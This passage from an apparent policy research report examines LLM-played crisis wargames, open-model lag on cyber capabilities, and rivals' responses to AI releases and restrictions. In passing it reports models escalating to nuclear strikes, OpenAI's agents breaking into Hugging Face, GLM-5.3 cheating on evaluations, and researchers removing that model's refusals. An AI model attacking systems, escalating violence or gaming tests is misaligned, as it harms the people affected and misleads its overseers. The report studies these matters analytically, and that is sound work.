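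They found the leadership much less convincing. The simulated Russia never threatened to use nuclear weapons or responded disproportionately, and its president never pressured another head of state in private. The prompt gave Putin's regime more weight than any other institution but did not describe his temperament or appetite for risk, so the model behaved like a well-run bureaucracy. Its institutions also worked together too smoothly, because the prompt required one unified decision and a one-line summary of each institution's view. That left little room for ministries to obstruct each other or for a security service to act on its own.

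Participants also noticed that the pressure on NATO rose in small steps whatever NATO did. The prompt specified only slight adjustments to the institutions' weights during the game. A NATO attack, for example, added 0.1 to the defence ministry's weight. This unresponsiveness is the most serious fault for testing response assumptions, because a simulated rival that acts the same way whatever its opponent does makes the two probabilities in the worked example equal. A planner who trusted such a game would conclude that restraint is pointless, even though the result came from the small weight adjustments set in the prompt.

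Wolfe recommends giving future versions a profile of the leader and much larger shifts in behaviour, for example after a humiliation. This would probably produce a more lifelike Putin. But whoever writes the profile has to decide beforehand how easily he takes offence, which is a large part of what planners would want to learn from the game.

The game may be better evidence about NATO's own members. The attachés represented their own countries, and after Russia's UN protest and staged footage, some wanted to keep up the pressure while others wanted restraint. Fifteen officers are a small sample, and the organisers did not set out to study NATO's decisions. Still, a developer that wanted to know how allies would react to a restricted release could use a model to create the crisis and observe how the human players respond.

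### Nuclear crises between models

Other researchers have replaced all the human players with language models. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead opposing nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next action, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The 30 available actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear attack, and both sides moved simultaneously.

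Panda and Reddie (2026) report in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that tactical nuclear weapons, meant for the battlefield, were used in 20 of 21 games (95%). Threats of strategic nuclear attack, aimed at a country's cities and main forces, occurred in 76% of games. No model ever gave in or withdrew, although models sometimes reduced the violence. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance.

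The results depended heavily on whether the scenario had a deadline. Payne's percentages imply that Claude won all six of its open-ended games against other models, but only two of its six games with a deadline. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games but won six of its eight games with a deadline, where it was willing to use strategic nuclear weapons. An analyst who had seen only the open-ended games would have concluded that GPT-5.2 played passively. The two groups of games also differed in what the sides were fighting over, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference.

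Payne reports that the games support Schelling's ideas about commitment and Jervis's about misperception. This support is weakened by the fact that the models were almost certainly trained on the work of both men, so they could play as the theories predict whether or not real governments behave that way.

League and Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, expected the same escalation in their own games. They gave two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, a long-standing border dispute and let the models set their own goals. The two sides carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the sides avoided war again, this time without demonstrations. Finally, they gave Red an explicit objective, to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the conflict turned nuclear. They ran each version only a few times,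 so the result is more a reason to run a proper experiment than a finding.

### Where the escalation comes from

Panda and Reddie blame the text that models learn from. The classic works on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and few strategists have written about how to accept defeat or stop a war after nuclear weapons have been used. Governments also overstate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on others believing they would use them, while officials express their doubts in private. A model trained on public text would therefore learn an exaggerated picture of how willing governments are to use these weapons.

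League and Dawson suspect that the goals researchers set affect how far models escalate. Payne's games seem to have pushed the models towards winning, since every game ended with a winner. The way moves are chosen may also matter. League and Dawson's players wrote their own moves, whereas Payne's chose from a list with many violent options, and models may be more likely to consider a nuclear strike when it is listed.

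To separate these causes, League and Dawson propose a few hundred runs of one scenario with one fixed version of one model. Some runs would have a menu and others free-form moves, and in each group the researchers would set the goals in some runs and leave them to the model in others. The explanations predict different patterns:

| Main cause of escalation | Free moves, own goals | Free moves, set goals | Menu, own goals | Menu, set goals |
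|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself, including its training text | High | High | High | High |
| The set goals | Low | High | Low | High |
| The menu | Low | Low | High | High |

With 75 runs of each version, 300 in total, the researchers would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 23 percentage points between two versions. That should be enough, because the differences reported so far are much larger.

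Existing games offer hints about three of the four versions. When models could choose their moves freely, League and Dawson saw little escalation if the models also chose their own goals, but a lot if they were given a goal. Payne saw a lot when models chose from a menu of moves in competitive scenarios. These results suggest that goals help explain the escalation, and they count against the menu as the whole explanation. But the two studies used different scenarios, and neither included a menu without set goals.

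The experiment would not rule out a milder version of Panda and Reddie's explanation, in which the goal starts the escalation and the training text determines what a model does to reach the goal. To test this, researchers could further train a copy of a model on accounts of how leaders ended wars and accepted losses, then have it and the original model each play the version with a set goal.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) provides some evidence that the game is not the only cause. Nine models each faced one decision in a contest between two fictional countries. Only the model's own country had nuclear weapons, which were already armed, and launching them would win the game with no possibility of retaliation. The available options, goal and earlier moves were the same in every run, and only the language of the prompt changed. According to the summary in *The Nuclear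 Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), some models recommended a strike far less often when the prompt had them reason in Japanese instead of English. This may be due to Japanese writing about nuclear weapons or to differences in how developers train models to be safe in each language.

Safety training could make models more or less likely to escalate. Panda and Reddie find it reasonable to suppose, as Payne does, that training with human feedback makes them more likely to. But Rivera and colleagues found the most escalation in GPT-4-Base, the only model they tested that had not had this training. GPT-4, the finished version of the same model, escalated less. This is close to a comparison of one model before and after the training, although human feedback may not have been the only difference between the two versions.

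Small changes in wording can matter as much as any of these causes. Elbaum and Panter repeated Rivera's calm scenario with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. They scored each action on a scale from −2, for steps such as peace talks, to 60, for nuclear escalation, and ran each version ten times. They also varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is.

| Version | Average escalation score | Change |
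|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, temperature 1 | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | −38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | −48% |
| Prompt asks for private thoughts on balancing aims and risks | 4.61 | −28% |
| Prompt asks for private thoughts on de-escalation | 2.76 | −57% |

The added instructions made up fewer than 50 of the prompt's roughly 1,800 words. The models took no nuclear actions when given the de-escalation instruction, though they had rarely taken any without it. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict the use of language models in national security are premature, because users can control escalation at no cost.

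That is a sensible reply to people who worry about models advising a general, but the same result is a problem for anyone who wants a model to imitate a rival. A planner can make State X aggressive or cautious by adding a sentence, and the game doesn't show which version is closer to State X's real leaders. Lowering the temperature makes the answers more consistent but not more accurate.

### Models as referees

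A model that referees a game can affect it more than any player, because its rulings determine what every player has to respond to. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, tested how stable such rulings are. Epstein took 378 player actions from nine games about the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Each player stated its odds of success, the referee turned these into a target number, and a roll of a 20-sided die decided whether the action worked. Epstein kept the actions and dice rolls the same in every version, so only the referee could change an outcome.

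Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each ruled on all the actions twice. The second time, 14 to 16% of outcomes changed when the models set the target number freely, and 3 to 6% changed when they could only adjust a number from a rulebook. Games averaged 42 actions, so a second ruling would reverse about six outcomes per game with free target numbers and about two with the rulebook. In a live game, each reversal would also change what the players did next. Switching from one model to the other added only about three percentage points to the share of outcomes that changed, a difference too small to confirm with nine games.

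The total number of successes can hide how often AI judges change individual outcomes. A panel of four AI judges reversed 40 of the outcomes the rulebook alone would have produced, but the reversals mostly cancelled out, so the number of successful actions changed by only 8. One of the exercise's published findings depended on just 15 rulings.

The rulebook makes a referee more consistent, though Epstein did not test whether any of the rulings were right. A rulebook also works badly for unexpected moves, which are often the reason for holding a game. An organiser who wants the referee to rule without one could replay the game under several referees and keep only the findings that hold under all of them.

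### Resembling people and predicting governments

Most efforts to check simulated players compare them with human ones. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compares six models with human results in four simulations of real-world crises, in which players chose from predefined actions and justified their choices over several rounds. Such comparisons can show whether a model could stand in for the human players, but not whether it could stand in for a government. A model that perfectly copied American experts playing China would also copy their mirror-imaging. A model that played differently might in principle be closer to the Chinese leadership, but it would score worse in the comparison.

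The evaluation of the AI Russia had the same limitation. Wolfe used experts' opinions of whether its behaviour was plausible as a substitute for actual Russian officials. Plausible stories are easy to produce, especially for language models.

There is also some evidence that models treat states differently. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* cites a study using UN Security Council records in which models generally favoured Western countries and disfavoured Russia. A model with that bias may play Russia as its critics see it. The benchmark also cites work in which rewording the prompt of a crisis simulation, or running the same simulation again, changed the models' decisions. To guard against such effects, its own tests repeat each question, shuffle the answers and add framing sentences to otherwise identical scenarios.

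League and Dawson call calibration the great challenge and suggest several partial remedies. One is to compare a model's moves with the mathematically optimal strategy. This would show how well the model plays, but a real government may not play well, and the optimal strategy depends on assumed payoffs. They also suggest testing models on historical cases and comparing them with human players, though the human comparison is only meant to show whether models play like people.

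A model's accuracy can be checked against past crises, because the government's actual decision is on record. In-Q-Tel, a firm that invests in technology for American intelligence agencies, has already linked its wargaming software to a collection of 496 past crises. But the model's training data may include how each crisis ended. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic games, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game. A model that repeats the record like this would score very well on historical tests and be useless in a new crisis. League and Dawson want to alter historical scenarios step by step to find the point at which a model stops following the record.

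A more direct test would be to repeat Green's experiments with models playing the parties, using disputes settled after the models' training data ended. A developer could do the same with competitors by having a model play Developer B just before each of B's recent launches and comparing its choices with what B did. There would be few cases at first, and the researchers would have to keep the model from looking up what happened. But even 20 cases would provide more evidence of accuracy than any of the games described here.

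A model's behaviour would be direct evidence about a rival if the rival's officials consulted that model. League and Dawson point out that governments may increasingly make decisions with AI advice, so it would help to know which models an adversary consults and what those models tend to recommend. If State X's officials asked a particular model how to respond to the cyber release, a planner could run the same model to see roughly what advice they received. The planner would need the right version and a similar prompt, and would still have to guess whether the officials took the advice.

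### From a simulation to a decision

Many people who use these simulations do not claim to predict anything. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defence institute RUSI, describes running a model hundreds of times through future wars, including one over Taiwan in 2030, to explore how escalation might develop. Panda and Reddie propose keeping people as the players and using models to write scenarios, help adjudicate and sort through the notes afterwards.

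Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues (2025) report in *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System*, an article in the CIA's journal, that In-Q-Tel's Snow Globe software can play allies or adversaries, invent new events, judge outcomes and run whole games without people. Some of its characters imitate historical foreign leaders, using descriptions from sources such as Wikipedia. The choice of character can change the course of a game considerably, but the underlying model matters too. Mistral-7B often drifted towards negotiation even when this did not suit its character.

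The CIA and In-Q-Tel ran a different kind of test in April 2025, a game in which six people responded to a fictional crisis with the help of AI assistants that had personalities such as "Pacifist" and "Aggressor". Three-quarters of those who answered a survey said that their assistant had suggested a course of action they had not considered. Probably only four people answered, since three-quarters of six is not a whole number. All of them thought that the assistants seemed accurate, but nobody appears to have checked whether they were.

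Brennan and colleagues consider a model's tendency to make things up an advantage in wargames, because it can fill in the politics of a fictional country from little background. They are right about games that aim to find new possibilities. A developer could ask a model for 50 ways State X might respond to the cyber release and lose almost nothing if some were implausible. But an invented detail could do real harm in a forecast of what State X will do.

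People disagree about how much proof to demand before such games influence policy. Rivera and colleagues warn analysts to be careful about predicting the future from games that models play. In *Shall We Play a Game?*, Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 100 unclassified studies of AI in wargames. They expect AI to surpass human experts at strategic planning one day, and argue that its influence on large decisions calls for more research into its safety and whether people can understand its reasoning.

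A stricter policy would require a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for one specific use. For a simulated State X, the evidence might include its record on recent disputes and whether its answers change when the prompt is reworded. No game described here could meet that standard for forecasting, though several might meet it for collecting ideas.

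League and Dawson answer that people should judge AI players against human players, not against perfection. This is fair, since officials already use human wargames whose accuracy nobody has measured. But human players make different mistakes from one another, some of which cancel out over many games, while every copy of a model has the same bias. League and Dawson accept this, so they want to study the models' biases before relying on their play.

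Officials may act on a model's output without knowing where it came from. CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes an intelligence report that circulated in the US military in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. The report claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. According to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, which relays the CNN story, an analyst at Special Operations Command had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo, and the chatbot had misidentified the material. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report.

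Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and aircraft were in the air, when officials examined the report more closely and discovered how the analyst had produced it. One of CNN's four unnamed sources said it "almost started a war". CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions.

A forecast from a simulated rival could reach a commander in the same way as the chatbot's mistake about cargo, though nobody is known to have asked the chatbot how China would react to a boarding. An analyst might run one model 200 times with one prompt and write that State X is unlikely to retaliate. In the standard format, this would look like any other judgement. Something similar happened without AI in 1983, when Thomson's placeholder lines about the Soviet economy became the agreed view of the American intelligence agencies. If analysts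 had to attach the prompt and show how rewording it changed the answer, a sceptical officer would at least have something to check before the aircraft took off.

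## How rivals have responded to AI releases and restrictions

Developers and governments can also learn from how rivals have responded in the past. OpenAI held back a language model in 2019, and the United States began cutting China off from advanced AI chips in 2022. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI restricted models with strong cyberattack skills, and Anthropic's chief executive asked the industry to slow down. How much a case like these can teach depends largely on whether someone wrote down beforehand how they expected rivals to respond.

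### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, but published only a small version because it feared that people would use the full one for fake news, impersonation and automated abuse. OpenAI's announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), calls this an "experiment in responsible disclosure". OpenAI accepted that some researchers could reproduce the model, but assumed that withholding it would limit how many did so at first and give people time to discuss the risks. It promised to revisit the question in six months, and few assumptions about how others will respond come with a review date. However, OpenAI gave no probability and did not say how many imitators it expected.

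The February version had 124 million parameters. OpenAI followed it with versions with 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. According to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI adopted the term "staged release" only in May, so the original experiment probably did not include staged releases.

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how others responded to GPT-2. A student in Munich reproduced the model and announced that he would publish his version, but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Students at Brown University published their own reproduction in August, partly to show that it could be done, so even students could match GPT-2 in about six months. Several companies and institutes held back their own models or released them in stages.

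OpenAI's restraint seems to have encouraged some people to be careful and given others a reason to copy the model. Two groups of students are too few to show which effect was larger. The institutes that released models in steps may have done so because of their own worries about misuse, and most of the people who wrote the report worked for OpenAI.

Solaiman and colleagues found people discussing misuse of GPT-2 online but almost no sign of anyone attempting it, though they admit that state-backed groups are much harder to monitor. Misuse was rare while OpenAI held back the larger versions, but this is weak evidence that holding them back prevented harm, because misuse stayed rare after OpenAI released them. GPT-2 may have been less dangerous than OpenAI feared.

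In August OpenAI wrote that a finding by one of its research partners, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version, could still change its plan to release the full model. By November other developers had released larger models, so OpenAI's decision mattered much less, since anyone who wanted a model of that size could get one elsewhere. OpenAI released the full model anyway, to give the field an example of a complete staged release.

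### Chip export controls

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department barred companies from selling China the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. Three weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, had said the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies. That aim specifies neither the size of the lead nor a date, so no Chinese response could have shown it to be mistaken.

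American officials were more precise about allies. One told reporters that the controls would lose their effect over time unless other countries joined. Japan and the Netherlands, which make much of the world's chipmaking equipment, agreed to join in January 2023 and had rules in force by September. The Dutch government had already been blocking sales of the most advanced machines to China since 2019, so its policy had to change less than Japan's.

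China responded in several ways, and most of them have other possible explanations.

| What China did | When | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Stockpiling: its largest internet companies reportedly ordered about $5 billion of Nvidia chips that fell just within the limits | By August 2023 | They needed chips for the AI boom that followed ChatGPT |
| Domestic chips: Huawei launched a phone with an advanced Chinese-made processor | August 2023 | The United States had already cut Huawei off from foreign chipmakers in 2020 |
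| Efficient models: DeepSeek released R1 | January 2025 | Developers everywhere were learning to train models more cheaply |
| Counter-restrictions: the government required licences to export gallium and germanium, metals used in chips, and later banned sales to the United States | August 2023 and 3 December 2024 | Few, since the ban came a day after new American controls |

China's export ban of December 2024 is the clearest response because it came quickly and cost Chinese exporters money. It is less clear that China's efficient models are a response to chip restrictions. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, the Chinese company Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about a quarter of the computation that OpenAI had used for GPT-4 three years earlier, yet Kimi K2.5 is far more capable. A shortage of chips gives a developer a strong reason to save computation, but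 OpenAI, which faced no export controls, used even less for an open model it published in August 2025. DeepSeek also trained the model underlying R1 on chips that Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023, so its success is weak evidence of what a complete ban would have done.

American officials later made almost the opposite assumption. In July 2025 the Trump administration let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to satisfy the controls. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the United States wanted Chinese developers to become addicted to American technology. Within weeks Chinese regulators had summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks and were urging companies not to buy the chip. The regulators may have wanted to protect Huawei's sales regardless of what Lutnick said. But press reports said his remark had offended Chinese leaders, and if it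 did, stating his forecast publicly made it less likely to come true.

People still disagree about whether the controls worked, partly because supporters look at chips and critics look at models. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that China was "several years behind" in producing frontier chips in quantity, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). He runs a company that competes with Chinese developers, but DeepSeek's founder had also said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on chips, not a lack of money. In models, China seems to be only months behind. Both sides can be right, because a country that is years behind in chips can stay close in models if it buys, smuggles or rents enough chips, or if it learns from the leader's published work. Without the controls, it might not have been behind at all.

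In 2022, officials might have stated the assumption in a testable form, such as a 70% probability that by the end of 2025 no Chinese company would sell a model as good as the best American model of six months earlier. To check that, they would have needed a way to measure how long Chinese companies took to match American models.

### Measuring matching time

How long a rival takes to match a model depends on which test people use, what score counts as a match, and what date they count from. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) defines the lag of an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, as the time between the first date a closed model scored at least as high and the open model's release. By this measure, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind in June 2026, because it scored about the same as GPT-5.4. It still scored well below the best closed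 model, with 51 against 60.

Epoch AI estimated that the best open models lagged the best closed models by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day in that period, it took the best open model available and found the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better, as measured by its own index, which combines many benchmarks. This test is generous to open models, because it recalculates the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results and counts the open model as level if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. If the open model's best-estimate score has to be higher, the lag rises to six months.

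Epoch's published scores also show how much the measured lag between closed and open models depends on the starting date. GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025, and the first open model to beat it was apparently Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6 more than eight months later, in April 2026. But closed models did not move far beyond GPT-5 until November, when Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5. Measured from November, Kimi K2.6 was about five months behind. A developer that wants to know how long it will have a capability to itself needs the eight-month figure.

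Epoch lists two reasons its estimate may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because developers tune the models to the public tests, and leading companies keep some of their best models unreleased. Interconnects adds that Epoch runs models in a simple standard set-up instead of the coding tools that developers train them to use.

The comparison also leaves out closed competitors, which are often much closer in capability. In February 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released models that scored within a point of each other on Epoch's index. The models came out on the same day, so neither can have been a response to the other.

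The best evidence on cyberattack skills comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) compares models on 70 short tasks and on simulated attacks against whole networks. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

GLM-5.2 matched closed models that were four months older on the short tasks, but on the long attack on a simulated network it only got as far as a model nearly seven months older. AISI had found that the open models of 2025 lagged by six to ten months. It considers the network result weaker evidence because it has few simulated networks and cannot tell whether a model stopped because it lacked cyber skills or because it lost track of a long plan. The networks have no defenders, so success on them does not show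 that a model could break into a well-protected company. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, which probably makes them look slightly further behind than they are.

The difference in ability between a leading model and a rival can grow even when the time lag shrinks. AISI also estimates the length of the cyber tasks, measured in human working time, that a model can complete 80% of the time. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length doubled every eight months, and by February 2026 had revised the figure to 4.7 months. The leader can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as a model six months behind at the slower rate, and 2.4 times as long at the faster one. The newest closed models then exceeded even the revised estimate, so forecasting when a rival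 will reach a fixed level is safer than forecasting how far behind the leader it will be.

### Restricted cyber models

Anthropic made a large advance in AI cyber skills in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, and gave only selected organisations access to the model. Restricting a release this way depends on the assumption that defenders will have time to use the model before attackers get something similar. AISI calls this period "preparation time".

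OpenAI, Anthropic's nearest competitor, released GPT-5.5 on 23 April. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, it was the second model, after Anthropic's Mythos Preview, to complete one of AISI's simulated network attacks. OpenAI must have trained GPT-5.5 before it could have known how well Mythos Preview would do. It also sold access to GPT-5.5 through its ordinary API, so Anthropic's restraint did not lead OpenAI to impose the same limits that month.

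In June, Andrew Strait of AISI said that open models might soon gain skills like those of Mythos and were perhaps five to seven months behind the leaders (Figueiredo, 2026, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*). Counting from April, open models would match Mythos between September and November. Results since then vary by test.

| Open model | Closed model or level it matched | Test | Lag |
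|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, April 2026 | Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AISI's short tasks | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI's short tasks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AISI's simulated network attack | Almost 7 months |
| GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Attacks on Chrome's V8 engine, run by Anthropic | 4 months |
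| GLM-5.3, August 2026 | The best closed models of early 2026 | Epoch AI's cyber index | 6–7 months |

*Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. Chance could easily explain that difference. The estimate of six to seven months in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* implies that GLM-5.3 had not yet caught up with Mythos Preview on a broader set of tests.

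Anthropic has a commercial interest in warning people about a free Chinese competitor, but independent tests also found GLM-5.3 strong. It completed three of the 13 attack scenarios the security company Irregular ran it on, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model. According to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), Irregular had first seen similar progress in closed models with GPT-5.2, released in December 2025.

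Irregular also found a reason to distrust tests built on public code. In a separate exercise, GLM-5.3 had to find flaws that researchers had planted in open-source software, and code it had memorized in training played a part in about 80% of the successful runs they examined. Closed models also use memorized code, but an open model released months later may have been trained on more public discussion of the same flaws, which would make its developer look closer to the leader than it is.

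Whether a model can "complete" an attack also depends on how often it must succeed. In July, AISI and CAISI, its American counterpart, tested Kimi K3, a newer open model from Moonshot. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 finished the 32-step attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models finished it six or seven times. If one success counts, an open model completed the attack within three months of Mythos Preview. One success in ten may be enough for a criminal, who can try again after a failure, but a military planner who needs an attack to work on a particular night would want far better odds.

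None of this shows that Chinese companies were responding to Mythos Preview. GLM-5.2 came out only two months later, and GLM-5.3 may already have been in training. A response would be easier to see as a change in the trend. CAISI's data since early 2025 show Chinese models improving steadily but staying behind American ones, so researchers could check whether Chinese models began improving faster after April. They would need at least a year of data, because a company that decided in April to put more effort into cyber skills might not release the resulting model until 2027.

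The Chinese government's reaction is harder to see than its companies' releases. If it responded by repairing its own networks or trying to steal the model, it had good reason to do so quietly.

Allied governments did more than wait for access. By June, Britain was trying out frontier models in its own cyber defence, according to DSIT and NCSC's *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), and Figueiredo reports that financial regulators were asking for more information. Britain had an advantage over most allies because AISI was already testing the models. Defenders elsewhere could turn to another supplier. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face used the Chinese model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. One company's choice in an emergency is not evidence of a general move to Chinese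 models, but it shows that defenders can have alternatives when access is restricted.

OpenAI did restrict its next big advance, GPT-6 Astra. When it began releasing the model in September 2026, it gave only a small group access to the full cyber capabilities. It may have been following Anthropic's example, or it may have judged Astra more dangerous than GPT-5.5. By December, Astra had been out for only three months, less than any lag in the table. If open models stay four to seven months behind, one should match Astra's cyber skills between January and April 2027. Anyone can check this forecast if they choose the test now.

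### The call to slow down

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay asking AI companies to slow down so that safety work could keep up. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* describes the steps. Anthropic would first give outside evaluators the same access as employees, whatever other companies did. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits, and eventually authoritarian governments would join. Competitors' responses from that date onward can be used to test his belief, described earlier, that responsible practices put pressure on them.

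| Who | Reply in September | Conduct by December |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Sam Altman agreed and promised evaluators the same access | Signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November |
| xAI | Elon Musk praised the idea, but thought research was unlikely to slow | Signed a White House accord on outside evaluation |
| US government | President Trump rejected a slowdown | Obtained the accord from six companies |
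| Anthropic | Promised to take the first step alone | Gave six METR staff employee-like access on 15 October; announced a pause in releases on 30 November |

METR is a nonprofit that tests advanced models. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic can black out narrowly defined details but cannot veto METR's findings, and that METR can publicly dispute what Anthropic removes. METR cannot access customer data or the design of the models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) attributes the arrangement to both the September commitment and the White House accord. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Google, Meta and Nvidia also signed the accord.

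OpenAI followed Anthropic about a month later but went less far. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI described the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge.

It is therefore hard to say how much of this Amodei caused. OpenAI might have invited assessors because of the accord alone. Altman said that pacing had been a major subject inside OpenAI for several weeks before the essay. OpenAI also had a good reason of its own to think about safety, because its agents had attacked Hugging Face. At most, the evidence suggests that when the government is also asking for a practice that requires little sacrifice, competitors will quickly copy it in a weaker form.

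Outside evaluation also does not slow development by itself, and CNA reports that the companies present it as a way to stay safe without slowing down. The second step, common limits on progress, would test whether competitors will accept a real sacrifice, but no such agreement had appeared by December. Trump refused because he feared losing ground to China, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*. That fear is another form of the assumption that "they will race anyway". Refusing does not test this assumption, but talks between the two governments might.

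A general slowdown would have been almost impossible to detect by the end of November. The best score on Epoch's index rose by about 9 points between August 2025 and April 2026, or 13 a year. At that rate, it would rise about 3 points in the eleven weeks after the essay. Epoch's margin of error for a single leading model spans about 12 points, so even a complete halt could have gone unnoticed. Anthropic's own pause is too recent for competitors to have made a considered response, so there is still time to record which launches they have already planned.

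### Staged release as a test

In a staged release, a developer deploys a capability to a few users first and decides later whether to go further. This can also test a response assumption if the developer writes down its forecast before the first stage. For the cyber model, the plan might read:

On 1 March, Developer A gives the model to 40 companies that maintain widely used software. It estimates a 30% chance that Developer B will sell access to an equally capable model by 1 July, and a 10% chance that an open model will match it by then. Developer A will not give anyone else access until it has compared these forecasts with what happened. It will suspend access immediately if anyone outside the 40 companies gains access.

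The plan needs indicators that A can observe. Scores on a named test are a good indicator of copying. For other responses, A could count attempts to break into its systems and requests for access from allied governments. A should also decide in advance what result would make it stop, because by July it will have customers waiting and will strongly want to read the evidence favourably. In 2019 OpenAI set a review date and named some findings that could change its plan, but it published no probabilities to compare with the outcome.

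Even one stage can be informative. Suppose A thinks B is equally likely to be close behind or far behind, and that B has a 60% chance of launching an equal model by July if it is close and a 5% chance if it is far behind. A launch by July would raise A's estimate of the chance that B is close from 50% to 92%, and no launch would lower it to 30%. A would then know much more about how close B is, but not whether A's own release had made B hurry.

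It is hard to choose how long the stage should last. In the first month or two, A will mostly see models that competitors had already finished, as happened with GPT-5.5. Real changes to competitors' plans take longer to appear, and by then an open model may have caught up and made the next decision unimportant. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that serious research on social effects usually takes weeks or months and sometimes years. Advanced cyber skills take four to seven months to match, which leaves time for one review, perhaps two.

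Users whom a developer picks for early access may keep quiet about bad results for fear of losing it. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes that a neutral board choose these users instead. The board could include an allied government's cyber agency, whose reaction the developer would otherwise have to guess.

A rival may also respond differently to full release than it did to the first stage. State X might ignore a model that 40 software companies use to repair their products, then react strongly when A's armed forces adopt it. The developer learns most when the stages differ only in size.

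### When a release cannot be undone

All of this depends on the developer being able to stop a deployment. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can block users, tighten safeguards or withdraw the model. AISI points out that a developer permanently loses these options once it publishes the weights, because people can copy the model, remove its safeguards and run it where nobody can monitor it. Kumari reports that Anthropic's researchers made GLM-5.3 less likely to refuse harmful requests while keeping most of its normal abilities. If Z.ai, the company that released the model, had scheduled a review for September, it could have learned from the review but could not have used the findings to restrict or withdraw the model.

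A leak can turn a staged release into a full one. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as an online service and planned to publish the weights later, but somebody leaked them after 12 days. The security of the weights therefore limits how long a test can run, so a developer that expects a theft within a month cannot count on a four-month stage.

Others can reproduce a model even when its weights are kept secure. OpenAI published the method behind GPT-2 along with the smallest version, and the students who replicated the full model needed little more. Rivals may also keep responding to a decision after it has changed. When the United States allowed sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China again in 2025, Chinese regulators did not resume encouraging purchases of American chips. By then they had Huawei's sales to protect, and they had seen that the United States could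 cut off the supply at any time.

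## Asking rivals and allies directly

A government that wants to know how another state would respond to a new capability can also ask it. The other state knows its answer may affect the decision to deploy, so it has a reason to give whichever answer helps it. Game theorists call a message cheap talk if the sender gives up nothing by sending it and isn't bound by it.

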